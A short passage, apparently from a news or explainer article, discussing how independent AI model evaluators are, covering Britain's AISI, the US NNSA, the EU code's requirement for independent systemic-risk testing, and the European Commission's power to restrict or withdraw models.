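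Government bodies such as Britain's AISI and the US National Nuclear Security Administration are more independent because they don't rely on developers for income. But they often depend on companies for early access to models, and secrecy limits what they can publish. Signatories to the EU code must have independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

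An outside evaluator can embarrass a company but can't overrule it. But in the European Union, the Commission can run its own evaluations and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.
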